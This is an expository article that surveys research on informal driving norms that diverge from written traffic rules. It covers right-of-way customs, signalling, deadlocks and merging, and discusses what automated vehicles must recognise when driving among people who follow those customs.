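# Learning unwritten local norms that differ from the formal rules

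## What an informal norm is and why it can override a written rule

Informal norms are unwritten rules that the people in a place follow and expect one another to follow. Drivers learn a written code for the driving test and then, over some years, learn local customs about who goes first at a particular junction, how far over the speed limit is normal and when to let someone in. Some of those customs contradict the code. An automated vehicle, whose software steers, brakes and chooses manoeuvres, has to drive among people who have learned both. Its designers therefore need a way for it to recognise local customs and a view of what it should do when they conflict with the code. Other AI agents meet the same problem when they work among people, such as in offices and software projects. Most of the evidence comes from traffic because researchers can stand at a crossroads and count how often drivers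 follow a custom.

A formal rule is one that an authority has set in a law, code, sign or written policy, whereas an informal norm has no such author. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri notes in *The Grammar of Society* that formal sanctions back up legal rules, while informal norms may have no enforcement at all, or only informal sanctions ranging from gossip to ostracism. On the road, the usual informal sanction is honking.

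### Conventions

Keeping to one side of the road is the standard example of a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and lasts because each person expects the others to follow it. British law requires drivers to keep left, but the economist Robert Sugden (2005), in *Spontaneous Order*, doubts that the law is why they do it. Drivers often break the laws on seat belts, working windscreen wipers and sounding the horn at night. Even people who drive drunk, a serious offence with heavy penalties, usually keep left. Drivers would have a strong reason to keep left even without the law, because everyone else does.

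David Lewis gave the standard philosophical analysis of convention in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out. A regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and everyone wants full conformity so long as all but one already conform. There must also be an incompatible regularity that people would have wanted to keep up in the same way, which makes conventions arbitrary. Finally, all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

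*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this as still arguably the received view, although critics have challenged almost every clause. One objection that matters for drivers is Margaret Gilbert's complaint that the definition contains no "ought", whereas people who share a convention generally think that others *should* keep to it. Lewis had already argued that once a convention is established, anyone who breaks it acts against their own preferences and everybody else's, so others will tend to reproach or distrust them. Gilbert answered that this shows only a tendency, not something essential to convention. She may well be right about the concept, but the tendency is enough for practical purposes at a crossroads.

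### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what most people in a place do, from an injunctive norm, which is what most people there approve of or demand. The two coincide in the case of keeping left, but they often differ.

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, showed how far descriptive norms (what people do) can diverge from injunctive norms (what people approve of). They put a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in a hospital parking garage with no bins, and observed whether 139 returning visitors littered. The experimenters switched the floor between littered and clean every two hours. In the littered garage 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, against 11% in the clean one. Each visitor had also passed a stranger on the way to the car, and half of them saw the stranger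 throw a handbill on the floor, which drew their attention to the state of the garage. Among those visitors, 54% littered in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one. When the stranger only walked past, the figures were 32% and 14%. Disapproval of littering was strong and widespread throughout, so the injunctive norm presumably stayed the same while behaviour changed considerably.

The main finding, that the state of the surroundings affects littering, held up in a 2021 replication reported in FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text from a group that promotes reproducible research. However, the later researchers found that one piece of litter could be enough to start people littering. In a second experiment, at an amusement park, Cialdini and colleagues had found slightly less littering on a path with one handbill than on a spotless path (10% against 18%, not a statistically significant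 difference).

The garage example shows a problem with learning norms by counting behaviour. While the floor was littered, a ceiling camera would have shown that dropping paper was quite normal there, but not what the visitors thought of it.

### Bicchieri's conditions

Bicchieri's account brings doing and approving together. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book, a rule counts as a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large part of that population meets these conditions:

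- They know that the rule exists and that it applies to this kind of situation.
- They prefer to follow it *provided that* they believe enough others follow it (she calls this an empirical expectation), *and* that they believe enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people need a further belief, that those others also want them to conform and may punish or reward them.

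A norm differs from a shared habit because people want to follow it only if they expect enough others to follow it too. How many others count as "enough" varies from one person to the next. Wearing a coat in winter is a shared habit in Pittsburgh. People there do it and expect each other to, but nobody would take off their coat on hearing that the neighbours had stopped wearing theirs.

Informal norms are easy for an observer to miss or misread. A norm can exist even when nobody is seen obeying it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report that the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, mended their roofs at night so that no one could offer help they would then have to repay. A norm can also survive when most people dislike it, if each person thinks the others conform because they believe in it. Prohibitions are hard to spot because the only visible sign is that people don't do something,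 and foreigners learn them by trial and error.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules that require some sacrifice to follow, such as waiting a few seconds to let a stranger out of a side street. She treats conventions separately because following them is in a person's own interest. "Informal norm" covers both, as long as the rule is unwritten and people expect each other to follow it.

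### How custom relates to the code

Customs on the road stand in three different relations to the written rules.

Some informal norms fill a gap in the written rules. Sugden (2012), in *Normative expectations*, describes a narrow bridge on the way to work where the highway authority never put up priority signs. When two cars approach with clear road between them, the nearer one keeps its speed and the other slows down. Nobody has to enforce this, because if two drivers meet in the middle, both suffer, whichever one reverses. Youssef, Plant and Waterson (2023), in *Narrow Passage Interactions*, surveyed 243 British drivers about narrowings where neither side has priority, and some said, without being asked, that the nearer car goes first. But whether drivers give way also depends on how rushed they are. When asked about meeting a family car, the typical respondent was "very likely" to give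 way on a leisurely drive but "unlikely" to in a rush.

Other customs relax a rule. On many fast roads, traffic moves a little above the speed limit, and most drivers see nothing wrong with that. The custom allows speeding but doesn't usually require it, so a driver who stays at the limit can follow both the custom and the law, although some drivers behind will get impatient.

The hard cases are customs that contradict the law, where a driver is legally required to wait but everyone else expects them to go. In *Behavioural Analysis of Vehicle Interactions at Priority-Controlled and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*, De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues observed such an intersection for 30 hours in the Belgian province of Limburg. Two roads of equal width crossed without signs, so every driver legally had to yield to a car from the right, but one road carried about nine times as much traffic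 as the other. Drivers broke the rule in 54 of 201 encounters (27%), compared with 8% at a similar junction with yield signs. The study's counts imply that drivers from the quiet road lost their legal priority in 46 of 115 cases (40%), while drivers on the busy road lost theirs in only 8 of 86 (9%). Ordinary carelessness would not obviously favour one road like that. Drivers seem to have treated the busy road as the main road, although legally it was not.

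That could be an informal norm or just a lot of people breaking the law. De Ceunynck and colleagues follow a Swedish study of informal traffic rules in holding that an informal rule has developed once behaviour against the formal rule becomes common in a particular situation. Bicchieri would also want evidence of what the drivers expected. There is some indirect evidence, since drivers from the quiet road stopped or slowed in 179 of the 201 meetings, while drivers on the busy road looked to neither side in 107. Each group behaved as if it knew what the other would do. But the observations come from one junction, in daylight and dry weather, and nobody interviewed the drivers.

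Two other things resemble these customs but are not informal norms. The first is an official instruction that overrides a rule, as when a police officer waves cars through a red light. The law gives the officer that power, so drivers don't need to ask whether other people usually obey the gesture. The second is a common violation that nobody approves of. Many people drive with broken wipers, but no one expects them to or minds when they buy new ones. Someone who copied the habit because it was common would have learned only a descriptive norm.

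### A game with two stable outcomes

A simple game shows why a driver with the legal right of way might follow a custom instead. Two cars reach a crossing at the same time, and each driver can go or yield. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the driver with the legal right of way, and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **This driver goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
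| **This driver yields** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, ranks the outcomes the same way for two drivers who meet at a crossroads. A crash is worst, and if both drivers slow down, they lose time and still have to settle who goes first.

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium in game theory, if neither driver could do better by changing only their own action. The two stable outcomes are those in which one driver goes and the other yields. If the other driver is going, yielding gives 0 and going gives −10, so yielding is better. If the other driver is yielding, going gives 2 and yielding gives −1, so going is better. The payoffs don't determine which driver goes. Each driver would rather be the one who goes, but this is still a coordination problem, because once one driver is set on going, both want the other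 to yield, and once one is set on yielding, both want the other to go.

The payoffs alone don't determine which driver goes first, so something else has to. It can be anything both drivers can see and both expect the other to act on, such as a traffic light, a priority rule like "the car from the right goes", or a custom like "the car on the busy road goes" or "whoever got here first goes". Each of these is stable if everyone uses it. Law and custom can therefore select different outcomes of the same game, which causes trouble when one driver follows the law and the other follows the custom.

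### The threshold

Take a driver from the quiet road who has legal priority. Let *s* be the share of drivers on the busy road who follow the contrary custom and go. Claiming priority gives −10 when the other driver goes and 2 when the other yields, for an average of −10*s* + 2(1 − *s*). Yielding gives 0 or −1, for an average of −(1 − *s*). So claiming priority pays only if

−10*s* + 2(1 − *s*) > −(1 − *s*)

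which simplifies to 3 > 13*s*. The share *s* has to be below 3/13, or about 23%. Custom doesn't need a majority to defeat the written rule. Once roughly one opposing driver in four ignores it, the driver in the right does better to wait.

The exact threshold means little, given where the payoffs came from, but its direction of change is informative. If the loss from a crash rises from 10 to 100, the threshold drops to 3/103, just under 3%. The worse a crash would be, the smaller the minority that can make a legal right not worth claiming. The calculation also leaves out the driver's duty to obey the law, which matters a good deal to whether a machine may act on such a threshold.

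At the Belgian junction, drivers from the quiet road lost their priority 40% of the time, well over 23%, and most of them did approach cautiously. Some drivers on the busy road probably went only because the other car had already stopped, so the comparison is loose and 40% overstates the share who would have gone regardless.

Suppose drivers from the quiet road do start to wait. A driver on the busy road then does best by going, because hardly anyone from the quiet road insists on priority. Going confirms the expectation that made the others wait. Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, quotes Sugden's description of how a convention reinforces itself once clearly more people follow it than any other, and how it can spread by analogy to similar places, as "first come, first served" did to the narrow bridge. The process favours whatever people already expect, whether that is the custom or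 the written rule. If more than 23% of drivers from the quiet road insisted on their priority, and drivers on the busy road came to expect it, the busy-road drivers would do better to yield, as the written rule requires.

Legislators can influence those expectations. The economist Kaushik Basu has argued that law is ultimately "nothing but a focal point", a way to give citizens consistent beliefs about each other, and *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) extends this to punishment: drivers obey the speed limit because they fear the police, who enforce it because they fear punishment themselves. Rasmusen (2015), reviewing a book on the subject by the legal scholar Richard McAdams, grants that much law serves to coordinate people but thinks that coercion dominates. The game can include both effects. If the driver on the busy road faces an expected fine of *F* for going without priority,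 going is the better choice only while the share of quiet-road drivers who insist is below (3 − *F*)/13. At *F* = 3 it is never the better choice, whatever the custom. A fine that almost nobody receives barely changes the threshold.

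## How drivers signal and settle who goes first

In the crossing game, each driver has to guess what the other will do. On a real road, drivers have a few seconds to improve that guess, and they spend most of that time watching how the other car moves. They rely only a little on waves, headlight flashes and horns, at least on ordinary city streets.

### Implicit and explicit signals

An explicit signal is an act meant mainly to tell others something, such as a headlight flash, a horn, a wave or a turn signal. An implicit signal comes from the way a vehicle moves. A driver who wants to let someone out of a side road has to slow down anyway, but braking early lets the person waiting see the decision in time to act on it. Edging forward from a stop line signals that the driver intends to go first.

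To count signals, researchers first have to decide which encounters count as interactions. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition from Markkula and colleagues, in which road users interact when the chance that they will soon need the same piece of road seems to influence what each of them does. The observer has to judge whether it did. *Road safety differences between priority intersections and intersections with priority* (Polders, De Ceunynck and colleagues, 2012), a thesis on the Belgian observations described earlier, uses distances instead. Two cars interacted if one was within 50 metres of the junction on the busy road while the other was within 25 metres on the quiet one.

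### How often drivers use each kind

Lee and colleagues posted observers at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich where people cross without traffic lights, on roads with a limit of about 50 km/h. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver. Of the 989 crossings they recorded, 701 involved an interaction. No driver honked, and two flashed their headlights. Of the 475 drivers with data on hand gestures, 19 (4%) gestured. About 6% of pedestrians did.

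Drivers' movements varied much more. At a Munich zebra crossing, where pedestrians had priority, 73% of drivers slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At the Leeds junction, where drivers had priority, 30% slowed and 7% stopped. At a mid-block crossing spot in Munich, none of the 25 drivers slowed or stopped.

These figures describe what people did, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But roadside observers miss subtle things. The team planned to record eye contact but gave up after a pilot because nobody could be certain when it had happened. They also asked 144 pedestrians who had just crossed what information they had used. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, and 27% of all those asked said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross. These answers include only what people noticed themselves doing. Lee and colleagues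 also warn that explicit signals may be more common on slower roads, at close quarters and in standoffs.

Dey and Terken, whom Lee and colleagues cite, likewise described explicit communication between drivers and pedestrians as "rare to non-existent". By Polders and colleagues' counts, drivers used the horn, a hand or the headlights nine times in 201 encounters at the Belgian junction where cars from the right had priority, and once in 182 at the similar junction with yield signs. Drivers may well signal more when the right of way is in doubt, but ten signals are little evidence. Drivers with legal priority gave eight of the nine signals at the first junction, but the counts don't show whether they were waving the other car through or protesting.

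Lee and Domeyer reviewed 15 recent studies in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* and concluded that road users communicate first through movement, then use explicit signals more often as they get closer to each other. One of the 15, an American observational study, found the fewest two-way exchanges between moving drivers and pedestrians at zebra crossings and stop signs, where priority is clearest. In another, German drivers kept a spoken diary of lane changes on the motorway. Of the cues they mentioned, 42% were movements of other cars, 45% were features of the situation such as the spacing between vehicles, and 13% were explicit signals, mostly indicators. These figures cover only what the drivers reported, and they may have noticed some indicators without thinking to mention them.

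Movement is more trustworthy than signals because it physically limits what a driver can do next. A car that has braked to walking pace can't reach the crossing point first, whatever its driver intends, while a driver who has only flashed the headlights can still either go first or yield.

### The turn signal

The turn signal is the one explicit signal that drivers use routinely, and the law generally requires it, but many drivers leave it off. *Interpersonal Communication and Issues for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stanciu, Eby and colleagues, 2017), a literature review, summarises two American studies of how often drivers signal. Sullivan and colleagues analysed recordings of 108 people's everyday driving and found that they signalled 71–75% of the time at intersections. Faw watched drivers at intersections over many months and found higher rates of 92% in moderate traffic, 89% in light traffic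 and 79% in heavy traffic.

Drivers in Sullivan's recordings were about five times as likely to signal on larger roads as on local streets, but Faw found that drivers signalled less in heavy traffic. If people signal when they think somebody needs to know, that would explain the first finding but not the second. Faw's drivers were also more likely to signal when the car in front had its indicator on, so some signalling may be imitation.

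A missing signal is therefore weak evidence that a car is going straight. Suppose 40 of every 100 cars at a junction turn and three quarters of those signal. Then 70 cars arrive without a signal, 60 that go straight and 10 that turn. Someone who pulls out assuming that an unsignalled car is going straight will be wrong one time in seven.

### What a flash or a honk means

A turn signal at least has an official meaning. A headlight flash used as a message generally has none, and drivers learn its uses by watching others. Stanciu and colleagues collected these:

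- the flashing driver is giving way
- it is safe to merge
- thank you
- a complaint to a car that is cutting in
- hurry up
- there are police or an obstacle ahead.

A driver who starts to pull out and sees an approaching car on the main road flash its headlights may be getting an invitation or a warning. The horn is also ambiguous, and researchers have listed five uses for it: politeness, emphasis, displeasure, giving an order and drawing attention to something. The manner of honking matters too, and Japanese drivers, for example, tap the horn lightly to thank someone for yielding.

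In the crossing game, a driver did better to go only when at least about 77% sure that the other car would yield, or 97% sure if the penalty for a crash is 100 instead of 10. A flash with six possible meanings will seldom justify that much confidence on its own. A flash from a car that is also slowing down might, mostly because of the slowing.

Explicit signals can still work. Stanciu and colleagues describe field experiments in which pedestrians made set gestures at crossings and researchers counted the drivers who yielded. In one, a raised arm with the palm out increased yielding by 29%. In another, only one of several gestures had a significant effect, and people misread many of the rest. The gestures that worked were large and unambiguous.

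Nobody knows how many crashes start with a misread signal. In an American survey of crash causes, "false assumption of others' actions" was the critical reason in 4.5% of cases. Stanciu and colleagues think misunderstood or missing signals probably account for some of those cases, but they found no good way to estimate how many.

### Who yields to the car from the right

Swedish researchers surveyed 1,276 people aged 18 to 74 about how they apply the right-hand rule, which also applies at the unsigned Belgian junction. They described ten crossings, told respondents that none had a major road, and asked how often they would yield at each. The right-hand rule covered all ten, so a driver who followed only that rule would have decided whether to yield based on the direction the other car came from.

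Direction mattered a good deal, but answers also depended on the width of the other road and on what the other driver was doing. As Polders and colleagues summarise the results, people yielded more often to a car from a road at least as wide as their own than to one from a narrower road, and more often to a car that kept its speed than to one that slowed down. One group of drivers said they always yielded, another said they rarely did, a third kept to the rule most of the time, and a fourth varied from one crossing to the next.

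That last result makes the local norm hard to state in a sentence, because two drivers from the same town may be following different rules at the same junction. However, the survey measured what drivers say they do, and "always" is the answer a driving examiner would want, so their actual behavior could vary more or less than their answers do.

The Belgian observations of drivers' behaviour support the survey's finding that movement is important. Drivers who lacked priority were more likely to take it if they kept their speed and less likely if they came to a full stop. Drivers who had priority were most likely to lose it if they stopped. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a driver may well stop after seeing that the other car is not going to.

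Order of arrival mattered too. Where yield signs gave the main road priority, the odds of a breach were 4.6 times as high when the car on the minor road got there first. So at the unsigned junction, drivers seem to have had two customs as well as a law: the busy road goes first, and whoever arrives first goes first. These customs can conflict with each other as well as with the law. Lee and Domeyer summarise German observations consistent with this, in which drivers and cyclists gave up their priority more readily if they arrived later, if they were turning right or if the other road user was already near the middle of the road.

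Looking may also serve as a signal. At the unsigned Belgian junction, breaches were more common when the driver on the busy road didn't look to either side. Polders and colleagues cite a Finnish study that calls this a psychological right of way, in which drivers who are convinced that they have priority don't look and drive faster. A driver on the side road who sees the other driver looking straight ahead has a reason to wait, though the other driver may not have meant to send that message.

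Polders and colleagues argue that confusion about priority is dangerous. They counted three serious conflicts in 201 encounters at the unsigned junction and one in 182 at the signed one, which is too few to compare. Evidence from larger studies is mixed. The thesis cites Dutch research that put the crash risk 34% lower under the right-hand rule than at junctions with signed priority, and Norwegian researchers who attributed the difference to drivers going faster on priority roads. The Belgian researchers also cite an overview of 14 studies in which signs cut injury crashes by about 3%, with a margin of error that includes no change. Drivers who aren't sure of their priority slow down, which may offset much of the danger from rule-breaking.

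### A new rule that most drivers don't follow

Until 2022, Britain's Highway Code instructed drivers turning at a junction to give way to pedestrians who had started to cross. Under Rule H2, added that year, a turning driver should also give way to pedestrians *waiting* to cross the road the driver is turning into or out of.

The word "should" makes this a weaker formal rule. *Two years on, half of drivers still unsure if Highway Code changes*, a report by the British motoring organisation RAC, quotes the code's explanation that breaking such a rule is not an offence in itself, but that a court may use the breach as evidence when deciding who was liable.

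O'Toole, Christie and Poulter (2025), in *Driver compliance with the 2022 UK highway code rule on giving way*, watched 809 encounters in London between pedestrians and drivers turning from a main road into a side road. Only 31% of the drivers complied with the rule. Drivers yielded more often to groups than to people on their own, and more often in the early afternoon. Women and taxi drivers complied more often than other drivers. The result for taxi drivers may not hold in other settings, since *Cyclists' interactions with professional and non-professional drivers*, which also used recorded behaviour, found that taxi and truck drivers yielded to cyclists less than ordinary car drivers did.

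The London study measured what drivers do, so its 31% figure is more reliable than any survey answer. But the figure comes from after the change, so it can't show how many of those drivers would have stopped anyway. It also can't show why the rest didn't stop.

Some of these drivers had probably never heard of the rule. In an evaluation by Transport Scotland, 75% of respondents said they knew the Highway Code well or fairly well, but only 52% were aware of the 2022 changes. For the others, the old code may have survived as custom. Pedestrians can help to sustain that custom, because if most drivers don't stop for people at the kerb, those people wait, and drivers can keep turning without stopping. Stepping out makes drivers more likely to give way, but it is somewhat risky. Poulter, O'Toole and Christie (2026), in *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions*, cite a study in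 which drivers were 1.83 times as likely to give way to someone already on a crossing as to someone still on the pavement.

Poulter and colleagues then tested what might change drivers' decisions. They showed 584 British drivers 32 photographs of junctions from the viewpoint of a driver about to turn, each for a second and a half. After each photograph, the drivers rated on six-point scales how likely they were to give way and who had the right of way. The researchers had edited the photographs so that the same junction appeared with and without a painted crossing. Half of the drivers saw zebra stripes, with the pedestrian either waiting or stepping out. The other half saw two plain lines across the road, with or without a warning sign.

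Drivers who knew about Rule H2 said they would yield more often and were more inclined to think that the pedestrian had priority. Both kinds of crossing and the warning sign had the same effect, and the zebra stripes had a stronger effect than the other crossing. The stripes were not a legal zebra crossing, which in Britain also has flashing yellow globes on striped posts. Without these, the stripes add no legal duty to stop. The paint therefore seems to work as a focal point, much as Basu says law does, by giving the driver and the pedestrian the same idea of who goes first.

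These answers are what drivers say they would do, and there is reason to discount them. The RAC surveyed 2,500 drivers and found that they were more confident that they themselves gave way than that other drivers gave way to them when they were on foot. The comparison between pictures with and without stripes is more reliable than the ratings themselves, because drivers who flatter themselves should do so about equally for both. The link between knowing the rule and saying they would give way is less certain, because people who keep up with the Highway Code may already be more careful drivers.

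### When the code gives nobody the first move

Unlike in the cases so far, the written rule sometimes doesn't determine who should go first. Suppose three cars arrive together at an unsigned T-junction in Germany, where people drive on the right.

- Car A comes along the top of the T from the left and is going straight on. The stem of the T is on its right, so it must yield to the car there.
- Car B comes up the stem and is turning left. It must yield to the car on its right, which is coming along the top of the T from the other direction.
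- Car C is that car, and it is turning left into the stem. It would cut across A's path, so it must yield to A.

Three drivers at a junction are deadlocked when A must wait for B, B for C and C for A. If they all follow the rules to the letter, they will wait indefinitely. German law tells them to cooperate but not how. Two drivers who meet at a narrowing where neither has priority are in the same position. In five hours of observation at one T-junction, Imbsweiler and colleagues classed about 9% of the interactions between vehicles as deadlocks.

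Drivers settle who goes first mainly by how they move their cars. In *Drive first or yield?*, the Karlsruhe researchers Strelau and Deml (2025) summarise Imbsweiler's earlier experiments. Drivers tended to go first if the other cars braked or flashed their headlights, and stopped if another car kept its speed. In this setting, then, they took a flash as an offer to let them go, presumably because a waiting driver has little other reason to flash. Drivers preferred to go first at a narrowing, but at the more complicated T-junction they felt more comfortable when somebody else did. This preference for letting others go first could lead to a standstill if all three drivers share it, or if one of the cars is an automated vehicle that always waits.

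Strelau and Deml ran three online studies with 98 people in total. Each participant watched videos of an approach to the deadlock from the driver's seat and said how likely they were to go first. Adding shopfronts, pedestrians and extra traffic to complicate the scene changed very little. But participants coming up the stem of the T were more likely to yield than those on the top, although the law treats all three approaches the same. They seem to have treated the through road as the main road, much as the Belgian drivers did with the busy one. Participants were also more likely to go first if a car directly in front of them was already driving through.

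The answers made Strelau and Deml suspect that many participants hadn't noticed the deadlock. They checked this in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations* (2026), with 140 participants and similar videos. One group of 33 had to say who had the right of way, and "nobody" was among the options. Most answers were wrong. People usually gave priority to one of the cars, most often the one from the right, which suggests they had applied the right-hand rule and forgotten the rule about left turns. They were also more likely to give priority to a car on a particular road when they weren't on that road themselves.

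The participants were about 26 on average, and many had probably passed their driving test within the last ten years, so the time since they studied the rules does little to explain their mistakes. Other German drivers may do no better. Strelau and Deml cite a survey by the motoring club ADAC of more than 3,500 German drivers, in which only 70% answered questions on the right-hand rule correctly.

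These studies measured beliefs and intentions using videos that ended one second before the cars stopped, and nobody had to drive. They are reasonable evidence of what people think the rule is, but they can't tell us much about how long a real standoff lasts or who ends it. The answers suggest that some drivers in a deadlock don't know that nobody has priority, so they may not see it as a negotiation. Someone who thinks the car from the right must go first is waiting for that car's driver to obey the law. To predict what they will do, another driver has to know what they believe the formal rule to be, which may be neither the actual rule nor a local custom.

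Over time, drivers at a particular place can develop a custom for who goes first. Researchers who analysed the paths of cars in 209 encounters at one road narrowing found that priority depended mainly on the direction of travel, not the order of arrival. A driver who followed the "nearer car goes first" custom from Sugden's bridge would have misjudged who went first there. Drivers who don't know the local custom can't rely on it, which may be one reason they dislike junctions without markings. In a poll for The AA's *Drivers most hated junctions 2026* (2026), 23% of British drivers named the unmarked crossroads as the layout they disliked most.

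### Gaps that another car opens

In dense traffic, whether a driver can go before a crossing car that has priority often depends on how a third road user is affecting that car.

For *Three Player Interactions in Urban Settings*, Nathanael and Papakostopoulos (2023) filmed a junction in central Athens for 986 minutes from the top floor of a corner building. Two narrow one-way streets cross there, and one has a stop sign. In 153 cases, a vehicle from the street with the stop sign went ahead of a vehicle that had priority and was within 25 metres of the junction. That is roughly one in ten of the encounters the researchers estimate took place.

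In 27 of these, the driver ran the stop sign and made the other car give way. In the other 126 (82%), someone else was already holding up the car with priority, or had just done so, and the driver at the stop sign used the gap. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos call this block-exploiting. In a typical case, the car with priority stops for a group of pedestrians crossing the main street. The driver at the stop sign can see that it won't move until they are across, and goes through.

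The researchers distinguish four types:

| Type | What the driver at the stop sign does | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Covering | Crosses or turns alongside the road user who is blocking the priority car | 60 |
| Ghost-covering | Uses the space that a blocked car leaves open, for instance when a queue beyond the junction keeps it from moving | 37 |
| Sneaking | Creeps out behind a car that is slowly turning or crossing, so that the next priority car has to stop | 18 |
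| Piggybacking | Follows close behind a car that is already crossing | 11 |

Covering and ghost-covering delay the driver with priority very little. In 79 of those 97 episodes, the crossing was over before the original obstruction had cleared, so the blocked car lost no time. Sneaking and piggybacking almost always caused a delay, which averaged about two seconds when the second car set off while the way was still blocked and just over three when it set off afterwards. A gap that one driver uses can also let the next one through. In one sequence, four road users crossed in under eight seconds before the car with priority got through.

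Nathanael and Papakostopoulos argue that block-exploiting can be socially acceptable, particularly when it delays nobody. They inferred this approval from what drivers did at one junction, where most knew the neighbourhood, and interviewed none of them. The best evidence is that blocked drivers generally put up with one car going through while they were stuck anyway, but began to edge forward when more cars tried to follow. The researchers read this as both a complaint and an attempt to close the gap. If so, edging forward is an implicit signal that works as an informal sanction, and it shows roughly where the local limit lies.

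The efficiency argument is weaker for sneaking and piggybacking. A driver who follows another car closely across a junction delays the priority car less but is more likely to hit the car in front, and the study measured lost time, not danger. It also left out drivers who saw the same kind of gap and waited, so it doesn't show what share of Athenian drivers would take it.

In more than 16 hours, only 27 of the episodes the study recorded at this junction involved a driver who forced a car with a clear road ahead to give way. A simple count of all priority violations would give about nine an hour, which might mislead someone into concluding that local drivers don't take the stop sign seriously.

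## Merging etiquette and the dispute over taking turns

At the Athens junction, drivers used gaps that somebody else had opened. A driver merging into dense traffic usually has to persuade a stranger to open a gap, and on many roads the stranger has no legal duty to do so.

### How a merge unfolds

A driver on a ramp looks for a gap in the next lane that they consider large enough. If there is none, they indicate or edge towards the line, in effect asking the driver behind a gap for room. That driver can ease off to widen the gap, keep the same speed, or close up. The merging driver then moves in, or drops back and tries the next car. Kauffmann and colleagues found in a 2018 simulator study that drivers in the receiving lane prefer an early indication of the lane change, presumably because it lets them lift off the accelerator instead of braking.

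A driver who is let in may wave, which is often all the other driver gets in return for the lost time. *Carrot and stick*, a simulator study of supervised automated vehicles, tested two stronger rewards. One system showed other road users how cooperative a driver had been, and the other compensated drivers for lost time with points.

Many people know this etiquette without always following it. Youi's *Unveiling Australia's Unofficial Road Rules* (2024) reports a car insurer's survey of 2,000 Australians. Depending on the state, 85–92% knew of the thank-you wave, while 60–63% said they gave it every time. For taking turns to merge in a traffic jam, the figures were 69–87% and 41–58%. These gaps don't show hypocrisy, because "every time" is a demanding standard and someone can know of a custom without agreeing with it. As the insurer words the merging custom, a driver who lets one car in doesn't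 have to let in the car behind it.

### Merging as negotiation

Experiments on merging often script one of the two cars. Stoll and colleagues showed people videos of a merge and asked how they would react. Shimojo and colleagues used a simulator in which the other car followed preset controls. Neither design allows the two drivers to influence each other.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, linked two simulators so that two people could drive in the same merge. In each of nine pairs, each person controlled the speed of one car, seen from above, as two lanes ran together. The drivers couldn't see or hear each other, and the researchers told them that nobody had the right of way. In every trial, the cars would have collided if both drivers had kept their starting speeds. The researchers varied which car was ahead and which was faster, in 11 combinations,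 and each pair drove each combination ten times.

Position largely determined which car went first. In five of the ten combinations that gave one car an advantage, the same side went first every time, excluding the few trials that ended in a crash. Each extra metre of projected lead at the merge point roughly tripled a car's odds of going first. For the same projected lead, the faster car tended to go second, and the researchers attributed this to its usually starting further back. Pairs took longest to resolve the conflict when neither car had an advantage.

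Without a priority rule, these drivers mostly settled on "whoever is ahead goes first", much like Sugden's "nearer car" custom at the narrow bridge. There were only 18 of them, with an average age of 25, and the penalty for a crash was just 20 seconds, so drivers on real roads may be more cautious. The experiment is better evidence of how people use the pedals. They typically chose one rate of acceleration, held it, and changed it at a few distinct moments, each of which gives the other driver a cue.

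In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), the same researchers turned this into a simulation, building on the framework in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023). Each simulated driver goes through these steps:

1. It plans its own path for the next few seconds.
2. It watches the other car's position and speed and forms a belief about where that car will be. Erratic movement makes the belief less certain.
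3. It estimates the chance that the two paths will overlap.
4. If this risk rises above a personal limit, it changes its plan. If the risk stays below a lower limit for a while, it goes back to driving normally.

Rules and customs shift the limits, so that one driver has more reason to act than the other even though both see the same danger.

The simulated pairs crashed in 29 of 990 trials and the human pairs in 28. This match is less impressive because the researchers had fitted the risk limits to the same 18 people. In two trials, a simulated driver accelerated and then braked after the other had also started braking, and it had to stop completely. Human pairs also misread each other's changes of mind, but none of them ended at a standstill.

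Siebinga and colleagues criticise automated vehicle controllers that model other drivers as only reacting to the vehicle. Human drivers also try to influence the vehicle. A driver who holds a steady speed may be refusing to make room, and a controller designed to expect a reaction could treat the refusal as a slow reaction.

### Two ideas of a fair queue

Where roadworks close a lane, the signs begin well before the closure, and many drivers move over as soon as they see one. They form a long queue in the open lane while the other lane empties. Anyone who drives down the empty lane to the front appears to be jumping the queue.

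Some drivers enforce the queue themselves. In *Do you use the zipper method when you merge?*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, the state legislator Brady Brammer describes "some guy in a big pickup truck" who straddles both lanes so that nobody can pass. This prevents a zipper merge, in which drivers use both lanes until one ends and then take turns. Road agencies in many places recommend zipper merging.

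Early mergers are right that the time a late merger saves comes entirely out of theirs, provided that the number of cars getting through stays the same. Suppose 200 cars are queuing in the open lane and one gets past the roadworks every 2.4 seconds, or 1,500 an hour. The last driver waits eight minutes. A newcomer who drives down the empty lane and merges at the front saves those eight minutes but delays each of the 200 others by 2.4 seconds, which also adds up to eight minutes. If 20 people do it, everyone in the queue waits 48 seconds longer.

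Now suppose the 200 cars had filled both lanes evenly. A newcomer joining either lane still has 200 cars ahead and waits the same eight minutes, and cars pass the roadworks roughly in the order they arrived. So a zipper merge that everyone uses also satisfies "first come, first served". Drivers can jump the queue only when others have left a lane empty. *Zipper merge*, from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), cites the sense of fairness when all lanes move at the same rate, and tells drivers not to worry about being "Minnesota nice".

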